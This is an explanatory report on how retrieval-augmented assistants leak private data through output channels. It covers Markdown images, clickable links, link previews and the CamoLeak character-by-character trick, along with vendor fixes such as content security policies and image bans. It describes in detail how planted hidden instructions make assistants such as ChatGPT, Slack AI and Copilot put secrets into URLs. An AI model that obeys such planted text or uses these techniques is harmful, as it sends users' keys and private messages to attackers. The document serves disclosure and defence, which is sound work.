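# Output channels as the attack surface of retrieval-augmented assistants

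## How an assistant that reads documents can leak them

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that answers using documents, messages or web pages that software fetches for the request. ChatGPT works this way when it searches the web or reads a connected mailbox. So do Microsoft 365 Copilot, which draws on a company's email and files, and Google's Gemini inside Gmail and Docs. Retrieval is useful because a language model on its own has no record of yesterday's correspondence. But it also means that anyone who can email the user, or publish a page the assistant might open, can add text to the model's input.

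In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. The aim is often exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it. Exfiltration also requires an output channel, meaning any route by which something the assistant produces can reach an outsider, such as an image in the answer, a link, an email, or a call to another program.

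### Retrieval and the context window

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text in its context window. When a user asks about a contract, the software around the model searches the user's files and copies the passages that look relevant into the window next to the question, a step called retrieval. By the time the model begins to write, the window holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the retrieved passages in a single sequence.

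The user wants the model to follow instructions in some of that text and only read the rest, but the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection, a term the software developer Simon Willison coined in 2022. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that these systems are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, and are vulnerable for the same reason, since they will follow instructions from anyone whose text reaches them.

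Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by using a "parameterised query", which makes the database treat whatever the visitor typed as data rather than commands. A language model has no equivalent separation, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can put markers around retrieved passages, or train the model to rank its instructions above anything in the data, and David C grants that such techniques make attacks less likely to work. But the model still has no inherent distinction between instructions and data, so some risk remains, possibly for good.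 Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also doubts that the problem can be solved once and for all.

### One request, from inbox to outsider

Take an employee who asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, one message of which came from an attacker.

The software must first retrieve that message. An inbox summary requires no effort from the attacker, because it covers every new message. A narrower question is harder to exploit, because the search returns only what looks relevant. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) calls planted text that no search retrieves a dud. The employee may notice nothing odd, because an email can contain text that a mail program does not display. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) says that whether hidden text reaches the model depends on how the tool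 extracts and prepares the email.

The model must then follow the injected instructions. It might not, because its responses vary between runs and developers train it to refuse such instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the more effective attacks have come to resemble social engineering, which relies on a plausible pretext, more than blunt commands. One such email, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, worked 50% of the time in testing.

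A model that does obey gathers the private data with access it already has, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into a server. The employee gave the assistant permission to search the mailbox, and it now uses that permission on a stranger's behalf. In the email that OpenAI published, the target was an employee's name and address in another message. Security specialists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies, arguing that, unlike classical confused deputies, they have no fix.

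At this point the attacker does not yet have the name and address. They are in the context window, or at worst in an answer that only the employee will read. An assistant with permission to send email could mail them out. Even an assistant that can only write answers on a screen can often leak them, because a URL can contain data.

### How a web address carries data

Opening a web page sends its address to the site, and sites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. The address can also carry data in a URL parameter, such as the words a visitor types into a search engine. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) illustrates the danger with a harmless example, an address on an invented attacker's site with a parameter called "data" and a placeholder for "something private" as its value. If a model replaces the placeholder with a document title and any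 program then requests the address, the site's owner can read the title in the log, even if the title never appears in the conversation.

Chat programs often make the necessary request unprompted. Many of them accept Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, links and pictures, and turn it into a formatted page. A Markdown image is a text code that makes the reader's software request a picture's web address. The model only writes this code, and the employee's browser sends the data in the background while trying to load a picture that may not exist. OpenAI names link previews as another background request of this kind.

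A leak through an image is therefore zero-click, meaning that the user doesn't have to interact with the attacker's material. The employee asked for a summary but never opened the attacker's message. If the assistant instead displays a link containing the data, the leak is one-click, because it happens only if the employee follows the link. Even a wary user can do almost nothing to prevent a zero-click leak.

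Web developers were restricting such requests long before chat assistants existed. An allow-list names the destinations that a system permits and blocks all others. A content security policy is a rule a website sends to the browser, listing the sites from which images and other material may load. It is in effect an allow-list that the browser enforces. The browser applies the rule whatever the model has written, so an email that manipulates the model cannot change it. However, OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request to a trusted site can end at an untrusted one. A very strict list also produces frequent warnings, which people learn to click through without thinking.

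### The conditions for a leak

Willison reduces all this to three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

Willison warns that an attacker can easily trick an assistant with all three into fetching private data and sending it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

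OpenAI uses an older distinction from software security between sources and sinks. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Untrusted content is a source, and sinks include external communication, following a link and using a tool. A sink can do damage without any data leaving, so OpenAI's pair covers attacks beyond the theft that Willison's conditions describe, such as a stranger manipulating an assistant into making a payment.

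Of the three capabilities, vendors usually remove external communication first. Willison lists 17 reports of such attacks on working products between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack, Amazon Q and Microsoft 365 Copilot (the flaw known as EchoLeak). Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by locking down the route out, which Willison says left malicious instructions with no way to extract the data they had stolen. The other two capabilities are harder to give up. Willison calls access to private data one of the most common purposes of giving a model tools, and a mailbox is of little use if it can't accept mail from strangers.

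This kind of fix protects only the product that receives it. Users can recombine the three capabilities without any vendor noticing if they connect tools from several makers, for example through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to language models. Willison also calls the ways a tool might pass data out "almost limitless", which makes it hard to close them all.

A defence can be placed on the assistant's input or its output. An input-side defence filters what the assistant reads or trains it not to obey planted instructions. An output-side defence limits what the assistant can send, render, fetch or write, whatever it has read. Critics of input-side defences point out that attackers can keep trying. Willison wrote in a comment on Google's defences that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" in security, because attackers look for the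 ones that get through and need only one success. David C adds that an attack can be rephrased in endless ways to get past a list of forbidden wording, and would have designers put more of their effort into ordinary, non-AI limits on what the system can do. In OpenAI's view, spotting a well-made injection is as hard as spotting a lie, and the context that would expose it is often missing.

Yet OpenAI also reports that most known attempts against ChatGPT fail because training leads the model to refuse, which is an input-side success. Some attacks also do harm through channels that an output-side defence would leave open. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an invoice email, found by the security company Barracuda, with hidden instructions for a summarising assistant to falsely list a change to a vendor's payment details as a priority task.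 The summary goes only to its rightful reader, the employee, who then wires the money.

David C endorses a rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent an assistant from using any privileged tool while it reads a stranger's email, but many people want an assistant that can do both. Judging whether limits on output are more reliable than filters on input, and how much each reduces the assistant's usefulness, requires actual cases.

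### Evidence of real attacks

Most of those cases come from researchers who found a flaw, reported it to the vendor and published after the vendor had fixed it. Such a disclosure shows that a leak was possible in a certain product at a certain time, but not that anybody lost data. Which flaws are known also depends on where researchers have looked. As late as July 2026, the security company Proofpoint judged that research and speculation, rather than observed exploitation, had driven "the vast majority" of reporting on the subject.

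Two large scans give some idea of how prompt injection is used on the open web. For the first, reported in April 2026, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Its researchers matched known injection phrases, had Gemini classify the intent of each hit and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw hits were harmless, typically security articles quoting examples. The genuine injections were largely pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries and attempts to keep AI agents away. Only a few tried to extract data, and these were crude. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but that percentage doesn't show how many there were. The archive also omits most social media and contains no private email, which is what an inbox assistant reads.

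*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, roughly one address in a hundred thousand. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers never display. Most of the instructions came from a few recurring templates. The count includes instructions planted for any purpose, so it measures how common the technique is, not how often it is used to steal data.

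Criminals are clearly interested in prompt injection, but it is less clear how well it works for them. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* documents tools on closed forums, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing planted instructions. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reported that the tools' makers are still experimenting and that it remains uncertain how consistently assistants will obey. Proofpoint guesses that criminals have not moved faster because deceiving people still works so well. Even so, Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* covers injection on live websites, including a scam page whose hidden text was meant to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler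 had found sites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into cryptocurrency payments. By October, Barracuda had reported real phishing emails that contained a conventional lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's assistant, though Mascellino notes that the company did not say how widespread the campaign was.

The most damaging case on record here involved Cline, an AI coding tool. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release an altered version that installed a second AI agent on users' machines without their consent. It was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The article relays an account that traces the theft to text planted in the title of a bug report, which an AI system read and acted on while sorting incoming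 reports. Any GitHub user could trigger that system by filing a report, and it had broad permissions, including the power to run commands. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the thief got the credential. Adnan Khan, the researcher who had found the weakness, said in a statement preserved by the AI Incident Database that he tested it only on a copy of the project.

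Legitimate companies can plant instructions too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) recounts how, in December 2026, a developer noticed that routine queries to Alibaba Cloud returned error messages addressed to AI agents. The messages asked for the user's login name, the computer's public IP address and the agent's own operating instructions, among other things. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning such messages as prompts. There is no evidence that any agent complied. The developer's checks indicated that the messages came from the company's real servers over a connection with a valid certificate, so a defence that trusted known senders would have let them through.

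## Images in chat answers: ChatGPT and the assistants that followed

The Markdown image was the first output channel that researchers documented widely. In April 2023, Willison's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* described an attack devised by Roman Samoilenko. A web page added hidden instructions to any text a visitor copied from it. If the visitor pasted the text into ChatGPT, the model followed the instructions and wrote the Markdown for a one-pixel image whose URL contained data from the chat. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, had privately reported the same weakness to Microsoft and OpenAI a few days earlier.

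### Why displaying a picture sends data

Samoilenko's attack needed no separate tool to send data, because the user's browser sent the data when it requested the picture. In a demonstration from Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, the chat showed no image, but the request still reached the researchers' server with a secret key, which they had deactivated beforehand. Odson and Morris (2026) studied Google's coding tool Antigravity in *Faking the Pipeline*. They point out that the assistant never runs a recognisable network command, so a user or a monitoring program has little to notice. They argue that displaying remote content deserves the same scrutiny as a command that opens a web address.

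### Microsoft's policy and OpenAI's check

Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, could read the web page a user had open. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* showed that instructions planted in a comment or an advertisement on that page were enough to steal other data from it. In the demonstration, the image appeared only a couple of turns into the conversation, so the instructions still applied after the first answer.

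Rehberger reported this on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft responded with a content security policy that let the browser load images from only four hosts, all under bing.com. This still allowed Bing Chat to show pictures it had created at the user's request. Rehberger's attacks stopped working, though Microsoft may also have made changes that an outsider couldn't see. Microsoft confirmed the fix on 15 June, but Rehberger's 2026 retrospective on Embrace The Red, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, dates the policy to May.

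OpenAI, which received its report on 9 April, instead told Rehberger that displaying such images was a feature and that it planned no change, according to his *ChatGPT Plugins*. Rehberger had warned that plugins, the add-ons then connecting ChatGPT to outside services, would let attackers exploit the weakness remotely, without getting anyone to copy and paste. OpenAI's decision was still "won't fix" when Anthropic fixed the same weakness in Claude later in 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*.

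OpenAI changed course that December. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web app now asked an OpenAI server whether the image's address was safe. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* welcomed the check but found it incomplete. OpenAI had not published the criteria, and some addresses on Rehberger's own server passed while nearly identical ones failed. Of 36 test addresses, one for each letter and digit, nine passed, so small amounts of text could still get out one character at a time. Each app also had to request the check itself, and the iPhone app did not yet do so. Willison (2023), in a note under the same title, called the measure "half-baked" and contrasted it with blocking all external images.

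Rehberger kept finding ways past the check and presented some at Black Hat Europe in 2024. OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, more than two years after the first report. ChatGPT now generally loads an address automatically only if OpenAI's own web crawler has already come across it.

Loading an image can reveal information about the reader even if the image's address contains no private data. In May 2026 Permiso's *ChatGPhish* reported that ChatGPT still loaded images specified by instructions on a web page when asked through Firefox to summarise that page. Each request gave the image's host the reader's IP address, browser type and the time of the answer. This could confirm that a particular person had read the page through ChatGPT, which is a much smaller leak than a stolen document. OpenAI's bug-reporting programme marked Permiso's first report as not reproducible and eventually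 filed the second as a duplicate.

### The same flaw in other products

Google's chatbot Bard became a target in September 2023, when Google connected it to users' email and documents. An attacker could then deliver instructions by sharing a document with the victim. Bard already had a content security policy, but Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* got around it because the policy approved broad Google domains on which outsiders can run their own scripts. Google confirmed a fix within a month. After the fix, the policy was unchanged and images still appeared, so Rehberger inferred that Google was filtering data out of the image addresses.

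Embrace The Red's *AWS Fixes Data Exfiltration Attack Angle in Amazon Q for Business* describes how Amazon Q for Business, an assistant for company documents, leaked data when a user clicked a link in its output. Willison (2024) reports that Amazon stopped the assistant from outputting links at all.

Google's NotebookLM answers questions about documents a user uploads. Willison noted in *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration* that Rehberger had reported an image leak in December 2023 and that Google had not addressed it when Rehberger published in April 2024. The NotebookLM team then got in touch and deployed a fix, according to an update to Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* (2024).

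GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers questions about a programmer's code, had the flaw too. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, GitHub confirmed a fix in June 2024, and Copilot Chat then no longer appeared to display Markdown images. Willison (2024) describes the fix more narrowly, as a block on images from untrusted domains.

In 2025 researchers found the flaw in several newer coding assistants. These can read files on the developer's machine, including the configuration files where programmers keep passwords and access keys. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* reports that a demonstration written before the Amp test "happened to just work" on Amp too. Embrace The Red's *Cline* found that Cline could read such a file and leak it without asking the user for approval. VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue*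 showed that a comment in a code file was enough to start the leak in the Continue assistant.

| Product | Reported | Vendor's response | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | Accepted the report and added a content security policy | Yes, by 15 June 2023 |
| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | Called image display a feature and declined to change it | Partly in December 2023; stronger check around August 2025 |
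| Google Bard | 19 September 2023 | Apparently filtered the data in image addresses | Yes, by 19 October 2023 |
| NotebookLM | December 2023 | Contacted the researcher after publication | Yes, by 19 April 2024 |
| Amazon Q for Business | By January 2024 | Stopped outputting links | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | Confirmed the bug, which it was already tracking | Yes, by 12 June 2024 |
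| Cline | 29 May 2025 | Did not assess the report | No, after more than 90 days |
| Amp | 14 June 2025 | Acted quickly | Yes |
| Continue | 20 August 2025 | Released a fix the next day | Yes |

Willison's observation that vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws fits Amazon, Amp and Continue, but Writer and Google acted only after publicity. Writer, a writing-assistant company, told the security firm PromptArmor on 5 December 2023 that it did not consider its image leak a security issue. PromptArmor published its findings on 15 December and learned four days later that the method no longer worked, according to the timeline in its *Data exfiltration from Writer.com via indirect prompt injection*. When Google's security intake gave no date for fixing a flaw in AI Studio, Rehberger tagged a Google employee on X. Google fixed the flaw within 24 hours, according to Embrace The Red's *Google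 AI Studio data exfiltration now fixed*.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to display no external images. AI Studio now does this, showing the image code as plain text. This removes the need to judge whether an image's address is safe. But a user who asks for hotels in Lisbon gets no photographs, and a summary of an illustrated manual loses its diagrams. A programmer asking about a function would probably miss the images less.

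An allow-list of image sites restores some images. Under Microsoft's policy for Bing Chat, users kept the pictures that Bing made for them but lost those hosted elsewhere. Researchers can also inspect a content security policy, which they could not do with OpenAI's check. Choosing the sites is difficult because each addition restores some pictures, but a broad entry can admit a server that an attacker can use, as happened with Bard.

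Google later adopted a stricter rule for Gemini, Bard's successor. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that a filter finds external image URLs in the model's answer and blocks them from rendering. Google says this makes EchoLeak, the image leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, "not applicable to Gemini". Users cannot see images from outside sites, much as under a complete ban, but the rule as stated could still allow images from Google's own servers.

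Gemini's filter treats links more leniently. Google removes those it finds suspicious, partly by using Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, and leaves the rest clickable. Checkmarx objects that a newly registered site won't be on any list of dangerous sites, so an attacker can put the data in a link and wait for the user to click it. Google closed Checkmarx's report in October 2025 after four days, as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The refusal is understandable, because an assistant that can't give its users links would be a poor search tool, but data can still leak with one click. Tenable's *The Trifecta* independently confirms that Gemini restricts images and links in its answers, which led Tenable's researchers to look for a way to get data out through Gemini's tools.

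Continue now requests confirmation before loading an external image, which keeps every picture available but interrupts the user. The protection depends on what information the request includes. Odson and Morris found in June 2026 that Antigravity requested approval before an image leak, but the model had written the description itself, in harmless terms, and left out both the command and the destination. PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* recommends showing the full address. Even then, the user has to recognise a disguised secret in a long string of characters.

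### CamoLeak and the withdrawal of images from Copilot Chat

GitHub appeared to have a safe way to show external images. Its content security policy blocks images from domains it doesn't own, so the many externally hosted images on project pages load through a proxy server called Camo. When someone saves a page, GitHub replaces each external image address with a Camo address containing a cryptographic signature. When a reader opens the page, the browser requests the Camo address, and Camo checks the signature, fetches the image from its original site and passes it on. A model can't put private data into a new, valid Camo address because it can't produce the signature.

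In June 2025 a researcher at the security company Legit Security found a way around it. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* rates the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10 on the CVSS scale. The attacker put instructions in the description of a proposed code change, inside a comment that GitHub's pages do not display. They took effect when another user asked Copilot Chat about the change. Copilot works with the permissions of whoever is asking, so it could also read that user's private projects.

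The signature check did not stop the attack because the attacker had collected valid Camo addresses in advance, one for each character, so Copilot did not have to create any. Copilot displayed the images in an order that spelled out the private text, and the attacker could read it from the order in which their server received the requests. Every address passed Camo's check because GitHub had signed it. In the demonstrations, the researcher extracted the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project and the results of a search for cloud access keys.

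On 14 August 2025 GitHub stopped Copilot Chat from rendering any images, including harmless ones. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by 'CamoLeak' Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports that GitHub also blocked this use of Camo.

The proxy still makes sense for ordinary project pages, where the author chooses the pictures before any reader arrives, so the choice can't depend on the reader's secrets. In a chat, the model chooses them after it has read private data, so its choice can reveal some of that data. If an attacker controls N permitted addresses, each request can carry up to log₂N bits. With 36 addresses, that is about 5 bits, enough for one letter or digit. ChatGPT's check of December 2023 had the same weakness, and Rehberger suggested at the time that OpenAI limit each answer to one or a handful of images. Such a limit would greatly slow the leak without ending it, and users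 would still see an occasional picture.

### Why vendors keep rebuilding a known flaw

In a retrospective, Rehberger counts dozens of these vulnerabilities since 2023. Some may have occurred because developers didn't know about the flaw, but Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each had it in other products after fixing or restricting it in one.

A fix usually covers one program that displays answers, but the same company may run many. After fixing Bing Chat, Microsoft had to fix its Azure AI Playground too, as Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* describes. In June 2025, the same month Google published its account of Gemini's image filter, the security company Noma reported a data leak through images in Gemini Enterprise, a separate product that searches a company's documents. SC Media says Google resolved it by November without disclosing how.

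PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a mock banking app that PromptArmor built on OpenAI's platform. The app blocked a malicious image before the customer saw it and flagged the conversation for review. When a developer opened the record in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer displayed the image and sent the customer's data to the attacker. Removing the image from an answer could itself prompt such a review, because it can leave an oddly empty reply that the user marks as bad. Hardly anyone needs pictures in a log, so the viewer could have blocked them with very little loss.

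Vendors also disagree with researchers about whether the behaviour is a flaw. Bugcrowd, which screens reports for OpenAI, closed PromptArmor's report as "not applicable" in December 2025. OpenAI had not seen the report, and accepted it in January 2026 after PromptArmor published its findings. Microsoft itself declined a Checkmarx report about an image leak in Copilot Chat in November 2025, saying that the attack required several non-default actions by the user, did not reproduce reliably and came with warnings. Those are reasonable grounds for ranking a bug lower, but declining the report left the channel open. Odson and Morris observe that vendors of coding tools have begun to classify the whole pattern as expected behaviour.

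Timing makes the disagreement worse, because a chat window that displays pictures does little harm until the assistant behind it can read both private data and strangers' text, and vendors often add those abilities later. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* rated an image leak in a Google developer tool as only medium in severity, because nothing yet brought outside content into the prompt. Rehberger found another in Google Colab, an online notebook for writing and running code, when the assistant did not yet read the notebooks. Embrace The Red recounts that Rehberger reported it anyway because he expected that to change, and that Google fixed it without paying a reward. Google later added the notebook's content to the prompt, which let planted text manipulate the assistant, but the zero-click image leak was already fixed.

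## Links that a user clicks or an app previews: Slack AI

An assistant that displays no images can still leak data through a link when a person clicks it or a program fetches it. In August 2024, PromptArmor showed how this could happen in Slack AI, which answers questions about a company's conversations on Slack, a workplace chat service.

### A private key and a public channel

In Slack, any member of a company's workspace can read a public channel, while only its members can read a private channel. Slack AI searched both kinds for its answers, including public channels that the user had never joined. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, the attacker has an account in the workspace, creates a public channel with no other members and posts instructions there. Colleagues would find that channel only by searching for it.

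The victim was a developer who had saved an API key (a password that programs use to access a service) in their own private channel. When the developer asked Slack AI for the key, the search retrieved both the developer's note and the attacker's message. The model followed the attacker's instructions and answered with what looked like an error message and a link for logging in again. The link's URL contained the key as a parameter. If the developer clicked it, the attacker could read the key in a server log.

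The attacker never gained access to the private channel and didn't need to know what was in it. Slack's permissions correctly controlled what each person could open, but nothing stopped the assistant from putting text from a private channel into a link to an outside site.

The leak would also have been hard to trace. Slack AI cited only the developer's own private channel, and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. Slack recommends following citations to verify an answer, but this citation would have led the developer to their own note, which would probably have reassured them. In a second demonstration, a request for a colleague's messages produced a phishing link, and that answer did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were somewhat random.

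On the day PromptArmor reported the flaw, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and connected Google Drive accounts. PromptArmor warned that an attacker might no longer need a Slack account, because an employee could download a PDF containing planted instructions and upload it to Slack. This was a prediction, since PromptArmor had finished testing before the change. It advised administrators to restrict the assistant's access to files until Slack fixed the problem. Doing so would have deprived users of all answers drawn from documents, and it would not have stopped the attack through a public channel.

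### Slack's reply and its patch

Slack asked for more information on 15 and 16 August, and PromptArmor sent videos, screenshots and explanations. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, and that it was "intended behavior" for all members of a workspace to be able to search and view messages in public channels. The attacker's message was in a public channel, but the key came from a private one.

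Slack's confusion is perhaps forgivable, since even Willison (2024), who had been writing about prompt injection for two years, found the attack "a little hard to follow". PromptArmor praised Slack's security team for responding quickly and attributed the misunderstanding to how new the technique was.

PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. The next day, Slack (2024) said that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack did not disclose what it had changed, so an outsider can't tell whether the patch limited the assistant's links or the messages it read. Slack's current safeguards include both kinds of defence. Its *Guide to the Slack AI Guardrails* lists measures to reduce the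 risk of prompt injection and "URL filtering to prevent phishing attacks", and Slack says it may modify or block a response that fails its checks.

In the attack PromptArmor demonstrated, the link already contained the developer's key, so clicking it would have leaked the key even if the developer closed the page at once. "Phish" is a slightly misleading word for this, because in ordinary phishing the victim has to type a password into a fake page and can still back out after noticing something odd.

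### How a preview removes the need to click

When someone posts a link in Slack, a preview often appears below it with the page's title, a description and perhaps a picture. Programmers call this unfurling. To build the preview, Slack has to request the page. According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, the company's servers fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to. By default they do this for messages from apps as well as from people.

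If an assistant posts a link containing private data and the messaging app previews it, the preview request sends that data to the attacker even if no one clicks the link. The request comes from the messaging company's servers, so a content security policy in the user's browser has no effect on it.

In PromptArmor's demonstration against Slack AI, the developer still had to click the link, so the attack did not depend on previews. Previews are a danger with other assistants that post messages into Slack as apps. Rehberger described this in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, also in August 2024. He had posted a link through a Slack app and found a visit from Slack's preview software in his server's log. Willison (2024) admitted that he had not thought of this route before.

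Developers can prevent link previews from leaking data with two settings on each message, one for previews of text pages and one for images, video and audio. Slack's documentation now advises them to consider turning previews off for messages written by a language model. But previews remain on by default, so protection depends on every developer knowing about the risk. In 2025 Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* reported that Anthropic's own Slack connector, which lets an AI agent post to channels, left them on. In the advisory's example, a developer asks the coding agent Claude Code to analyse a file that contains invisible instructions. The agent then reads the developer's stored secrets and posts a link containing them to Slack.

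### Agents that people reach through messaging apps

By early 2026, many people were using AI agents through the messaging apps they already used. In February, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* warned that link previews exposed these users too. OpenClaw, then a very popular agent, was vulnerable when people used it through Telegram with default settings.

PromptArmor set up a website where people could test their own combination of agent and app. The site logged each preview request along with any data in the address. Visitors could say which agent had caused a request, or report that an agent had caused none. This tested whether the output channel was open, not how easily planted text could manipulate the model.

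Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack*, a second-hand summary of the results, lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, as the most frequently affected combination. Discord with OpenClaw and Slack with the coding tool Cursor came next. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also names Teams with Copilot Studio, Slack and Discord. The ranking is uncertain because volunteers chose what to test and a widely used product would collect more reports. The differences within a single product are more informative. OpenClaw was less vulnerable through WhatsApp than through Discord, and in Slack, Claude was less vulnerable than Cursor's bot, so the risk depends on both the agent and the app.

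OpenClaw users can turn off link previews in Telegram by setting "linkPreview" to false in the agent's configuration file. PromptArmor reports that its test site then stopped receiving data. This is probably one of the least disruptive output-side defences, because the user loses only a title and a thumbnail and the link still works. However, data can still leak if the user clicks the link.

PromptArmor wants messaging companies to let developers control link previews, and agent developers to use that control or pass the choice on to their users. It also suggests preview settings for individual chats and channels, so that a team could keep previews for links that colleagues post and turn them off wherever an agent writes.

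### Whether a click is consent

When nothing requests the address automatically, the leak depends on the user clicking the link. Checkmarx writes that vendors of AI agents generally see this type of unsafe behaviour as a risk the user accepts and must manage. Google and Microsoft declined Checkmarx's reports on Gemini and Copilot Chat and explained their own positions.

Google gave two different reasons for not changing how it handles links. It closed the report as infeasible to fix, but its written reply said that the issue was not severe enough to track as a security bug, and that its reward programme covers only flaws that "substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data". An API key in a stranger's server log would seem to meet that description, so Google presumably gave weight to the fact that the user has to click the link first. Checkmarx called the refusal acceptable,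 but argued that users should get a warning if Google is leaving the risk to them.

Microsoft declined the report of a zero-click image leak partly because it assumes that people review and trust the code they choose to run, a principle it calls "Workplace Trust". It did pass the report to its engineers to explore making the behaviour more transparent to users. Checkmarx expects that Microsoft would not fix a link leak either, which is a fair guess, but Microsoft did not rule on links in that exchange.

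Microsoft has taken data leaks through links more seriously elsewhere. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) lists clickable links as an exfiltration technique and says it has blocked "the generation of certain untrusted links". Where it can't adequately detect or block a harmful result, it relies on the user's explicit consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft concedes that such steps make a product less convenient.

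Microsoft has also fixed a flaw that required a click. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Varonis obtained a user's name, location and details of events from the user's Copilot chat history. The user only had to click a link in an email, and the theft continued after they closed the chat. The case differs slightly from Slack AI's because the click started the attack but did not itself carry the stolen data. Still, Microsoft evidently did not think that the user, by clicking, had agreed to everything that followed.

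Letting users decide whether to click has some merit. People have long received links from strangers, and Checkmarx accepts that the danger is not unique to AI. Permiso, whose report on ChatGPT is mostly critical, notes that users can hover over a link to see where it leads, and that browsers and company security software can flag suspicious sites. In PromptArmor's demonstration, hovering over the link revealed the attacker's site and the key.

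But few people check a link's address when they think they are just logging in again. The link text need not resemble the address, and Rehberger adds that an attacker can make the data in the address invisible to the user. In that case, even a careful look would show nothing wrong.

A link also gains credibility by appearing in the assistant's answer. Permiso found that when ChatGPT summarised a web page, links planted in the page appeared in the answer with no label showing where they came from. One was part of a fake security alert about a new device on the user's account. A person who would delete such an alert from their inbox might well believe it in ChatGPT. Permiso also got ChatGPT to display a QR code. Scanning it opens the site on the user's phone, so hovering over a link to check it doesn't help, and neither does the security software on the computer.

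Someone who clicks a link has agreed to visit a page. If they don't know the address contains a password, it is hard to see how they have also agreed to send that password to the page's owner. The researchers have the better argument here, though that doesn't mean vendors can easily do much about it.

### When the user wants the data in the link

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links* gives an example of how a useful link can reveal personal information. Someone asks ChatGPT where to find cars for sale nearby. ChatGPT has information that the person lives in London, so it links directly to a car-search page for London. A helpful assistant should provide that link, but following it also reveals to the car-search company that the visitor lives in London.

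A filter that removed every link containing personal information would remove the one in OpenAI's example. The user would have to start from the site's front page and type in the city, which is a small nuisance once but would happen with every search for a local restaurant, train or doctor. A filter that only deleted search terms from the end of an address would leave the city in, because "London" is in the path, the section of the address that identifies a page. Microsoft notes that stolen data can also be sent in the path or in the site's name.

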